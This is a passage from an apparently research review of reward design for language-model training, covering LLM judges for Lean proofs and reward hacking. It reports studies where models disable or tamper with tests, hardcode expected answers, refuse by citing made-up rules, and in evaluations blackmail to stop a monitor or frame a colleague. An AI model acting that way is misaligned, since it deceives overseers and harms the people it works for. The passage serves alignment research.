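| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.5 | $0.029 |

In one case, the first version of a proof rebuilt a result already in Mathlib, and the final version replaced it with a single line. Every judge marked down the longer proof in every run. A judge with access to the library can catch this kind of duplication, which Lean's verdict doesn't show.

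All six judges did clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, which corresponds to a positive $J$, so training would on average move in the right direction if their errors were random. However, rerunning the same judge reversed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5 may also have had an advantage as a judge because it had helped select the test cases, by picking revisions with significant differences. GRPO would compare several proofs by the same policy, and these may differ less than a rejected draft and its accepted revision.

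Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Those judges compared answers with a reference, so the thresholds may not apply to judging proof quality. But nothing in the experiment suggests that 80.8% accuracy is enough for a judge to supply the whole reward.

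A judge can be less accurate if it scores only proofs that the verifier has accepted, because its mistakes can then make the policy's proofs less readable or useful but not invalid. GRPO can still magnify the judge's noise when every proof in a group passes, however small the rubric's share of the reward, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Averaging several judgments or omitting that division would help.

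The gate also saves money. Scoring 200,000 attempts with Claude Sonnet 5 would cost roughly $139,000, at about $0.70 per proof. If Lean accepted 10% of them and the judge scored only those, the cost would be about $13,900. *ProofJudge* proposes reinforcement learning with its scores as future work, so it is not yet known whether policies would learn to write better proofs or only ones that the judge scores higher.

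Simple measurements cannot easily replace this judge. *Lean Census* (2026) compared AI-written Lean code with Mathlib, partly by counting claims proved inside a larger proof instead of as separate lemmas. Mathlib's subject areas differ by a factor of seventeen on this measure, so a single limit for all of mathematics would penalize some areas for their normal style.

Judging whether a proof does the requested work may be easier than judging its quality. *APE-Bench* (2025) evaluates changes to Mathlib by compiling the code and, if it compiles, having three judges vote on whether it does what the task required. The judges agreed with human experts in 90.6% of cases. This figure isn't directly comparable with the ProofJudge figures because it measures agreement on accepting or rejecting one change rather than ranking two.

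### When each design fits

| Design | Quality of the specification | Policy's success rate | Judge | Cost of a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Too weak to decide alone | Can be low | Must withstand training | Low |
| Gate | Sound | Most groups need a pass | Can be less accurate | High |
| Per criterion | Covers part of the task | Can be low if few criteria are essential | Must be reliable on the essential criteria it decides | High for a few known faults |
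| Filter | Varies between tasks | Must be adequate on the tasks that remain | Must recognize weak specifications | High, if people can also check the specifications |

The hardest case is a policy that rarely succeeds at tasks with weak specifications. A gate would give it little to learn from, and most of its few successes might be shortcuts. A sum would provide a signal, but mainly from the judge. Repairing the specification helps more than changing the formula. In the sorting example, the developer can add a requirement that the result contain the same numbers as the input, which Dafny can check, and the shortcut will fail. If the specification is sound but successes are rare, bands can give partial credit while scoring every accepted proof above every rejected one.

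A developer can combine these designs. Yu and colleagues, for example, filter tasks, choose a checker for each criterion and withhold the reward when a response fails an essential criterion. The training reward can also differ from the rule for releasing an output to users. The near miss may deserve credit because it is close to a verified sorting program, but a harness should still withhold it until the proof passes.

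## What models learn from cheating a reward

A policy that exploits its reward may also start to cheat on other tasks, or misbehave in ways that training never rewarded. Models later trained on its outputs can learn the same behavior.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which models fine-tuned on insecure code praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

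In that experiment the model imitated examples that researchers had prepared. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* tested whether reinforcement learning can have the same effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the design. Anthropic's researchers used coding environments from the company's production training in which certain shortcuts would pass the tests. They told Claude models about the shortcuts, either with hints in the prompt or by first fine-tuning the models on synthetic documents that described them. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the tests. Once the models had learned to cheat, the researchers ran six evaluations on unrelated matters and averaged the rates of misaligned behaviour.

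Later studies reused two of these evaluations. In one, the model receives information that a new monitoring system will soon detect misaligned AI, and can use blackmail to stop the system. In the other, a trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules.

According to Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, Anthropic's models went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, list three changes to training that reduced the effect:

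- preventing the hacking itself
- safety training on a diverse set of situations
- inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating on these tasks is acceptable

With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat. The usual explanation for why this helps is that the model no longer learns to see cheating as something a bad assistant does. Jose and Stastny describe inoculation prompting as the most reliable of the remedies Anthropic tested.

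### Replications with open models

Anthropic's environments and model weights are private, so other researchers rebuilt the experiment with open models.

| Study | Models | Told about the shortcuts? | Wider misalignment | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | yes | strong | prevented it |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | yes | inconsistent | no clear benefit |
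| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | yes | clear | prevented it |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B | no | almost none | not tested |

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four models on programming-contest problems with three known shortcuts. Most of the models learned to cheat, but few became broadly misaligned. One of the worst runs, with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, had an average misalignment rate of 12.8% across the six evaluations. About 10.8 of those percentage points (65/6) came from a single scenario, in which the model framed its colleague in 65% of trials. A control model that could not cheat also drifted slightly towards misalignment. The team's grader counted only clear ill intent, not confusion or gibberish, so these rates may be lower than Anthropic's method would have given.

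Jose and Stastny got a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so cheating was the way to pass. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned. With inoculation prompts, the models cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

The disagreement over inoculation may have arisen because Golechha and colleagues' test produced too little misalignment for inoculation to prevent. They tested it on their smallest Olmo model, with one run per prompt and a penalty for moving far from the starting model. They later found signs that this penalty reduces misalignment.

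Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws in training environments. The model came to endorse this view and defended it in debate, but after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55) than those of cheating models that had not seen the documents (0.25 to 0.36). Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

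Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on varied coding environments, many of which required different exploits, and never told the models that shortcuts existed. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated more on new tasks, including a chess test. They scored close to zero on Anthropic's six misalignment evaluations, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring scenario, as it had before training. The researchers also added a prompt calling reward hacking evil, so that the model would have to defy it to earn reward. The model soon went back to cheating, and the misalignment scores hardly changed.

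Both models can become misaligned, as they did when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on bad examples. One possible explanation is that describing the shortcuts beforehand leads a model to treat cheating as a single trait and associate it with bad character. The choice of model may matter as much. Golechha and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-120B, the only model the two studies share, and the results for it roughly agree. In their study, hints in the prompt led it to cheat with almost no increase in misalignment.

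The effect may also be weaker than published results suggest. A commenter on *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that several private attempts to produce misalignment this way failed and went unpublished. The comment gives no details, so it is weak evidence by itself. Another commenter quotes an OpenAI analysis that found no misaligned persona in a model that seemed to seek reward. But that model rarely succeeded at hacking during training, so it provides little evidence about what models learn from successful hacking.

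### Misalignment that appears only on cue

A model that passes the usual evaluations may still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template. Further training on up to 10,000 harmless examples did not remove this kind of misalignment.

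Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. Prompts that resembled the inoculation text could trigger misalignment, even when they meant the opposite. The effect was smaller but didn't disappear when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the size of the problem in reinforcement learning is uncertain. The problem matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production training, as Dubiński and colleagues note. Anthropic also reports that it is hard to predict which prompts will work and that longer training sometimes weakens the inoculation.

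Yudelson and Ivanov's evaluations could also have missed misalignment that appears only with prompts like those used in training.

### How one model inherits cheating from another

Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by having it imitate a stronger model's solutions. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that cheating can spread this way. Its tasks are arithmetic puzzles, such as combining 3, 5 and 7 to make 22. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both, so it can earn the reward either by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. A separate check, which training never uses, records whether the model solved the original puzzle.

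OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions. The researchers followed common practice and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, contained cheating. When o4-mini could not solve a puzzle, it sometimes disabled the check, which let those examples pass the filter.

Gupta and Joshi found that two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without any imitation stage. They then fine-tuned the other six on o4-mini's examples and trained them again. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began cheating within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. They cheated on 80% to 90% of attempts at the peak. Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated, and two smaller models did so less than 20% of the time.

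GRPO's arithmetic helps explain how so few examples can matter. Training can reinforce only what the policy already produces, and most of the models did not find the exploit without help. Suppose that imitation leads a model to cheat in 1.2% of its attempts. In groups of eight, the share containing at least one cheat is then

$$1 - 0.988^8 \approx 9\%$$

If the honest attempts in such a group fail, the update strongly favours the cheat.

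In a second test, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. Higher shares made cheating more likely, though Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models that had cheated little before, reached a rate of about 80% at shares of 5%, 10% and 20%. It reached that rate sooner when the share was higher.

The models also inherited a particular method of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without examples, instead changed the number the puzzle asked for.

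On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, models cheated by writing programs that returned the answers expected by the visible tests. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any training to 38% after reinforcement learning. A language model identified these cases, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with people's.

Removing the cheating examples before imitation began was the most effective remedy. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy. Penalizing detected tampering also worked without ruining performance. A strict prompt forbidding tampering reduced cheating, but the model stopped solving puzzles altogether.

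Removing the examples of cheating requires a stronger check than the reward. Khalifa and colleagues could compare each answer with the original puzzle, but a developer who collects verified Dafny programs for a model to imitate has no such exact reference if the specifications are weak.

### Do verifiers and judges teach different habits?

A policy can cheat a verifier only by finding something the program doesn't test, but a judge can also be misled by how an answer sounds. Gaming a verifier might therefore teach a model to search for loopholes, while gaming a judge might teach it to persuade, pad and overclaim. The direct evidence for parts of each claim comes from separate studies with different models and tasks, so the contrast between them is a conjecture.

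The best evidence on verifiers comes from the controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues. Only the policy trained with the weaker checker learned to list trains instead of finding a rule. They also found that GPT-5 mini gave 0 such answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high, so some of the extra reasoning may go into finding shortcuts.

Training a model on some exploits can also lead it to use others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models used others more often whether or not the prompt asked them to cheat, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

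"Searching for loopholes" may overstate what the models learned, however. In a new environment, Yudelson and Ivanov's models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped, missing others that would have worked. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, not a general drive to get reward. Khalifa and colleagues do describe a general disposition to exploit rewards, but HumanEval is also a coding benchmark with visible tests. Both sets of results are consistent with a habit of exploiting rewards that spreads mainly to similar tasks.

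The clearest example of policies learning to persuade a judge comes from the study by Liu and colleagues, where policies learned a refusal formula in which they cited made-up rules and then vouched for their own refusals. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* links rubric rewards to padding, but only through correlations. The self-praise in the experiments by Wang and colleagues is weaker evidence, because the researchers had planted a preference for it in the judge. However, they also cite reports of self-praise, flattery and excessive length from training with ordinary judges.

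Rewards based on human approval can also make a model more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested how well people could tell whether a model's answers to questions were correct. People's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after the model was trained with a reward designed for the task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% after it was trained with a more general reward. People accepted a larger share of the wrong answers. These rewards were not rubrics, so the result supports the claim about judges only by analogy.

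What a model learns from cheating may depend less on the kind of scorer than on what the scorer fails to check. A program that accepts any answer containing "Certainly" teaches a model to open with that word, a habit one might expect a judge to teach. A judge that reads code without running it could teach a model to exploit untested cases. Helff and colleagues found answers that disguised a list of trains as a general rule, and they worry that training rewards concealment. But their checker would have accepted the plain list too, so the disguise earned no extra reward.

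It is also unclear whether gaming a judge leads to blackmail or sabotage, since the replications of Anthropic's study all rewarded passing tests. The same uncertainty applies to specification hacking, because the experiments taught models to tamper with tests or copy expected answers, not to satisfy a weak formal statement. The success of inoculation prompting suggests that wider misalignment depends on a model associating its behaviour with wrongdoing. If so, exploiting a weak specification might cause less misalignment than disabling a test, since a program that returns 0 because its contract allows it has not tampered with anything, but this is conjecture.
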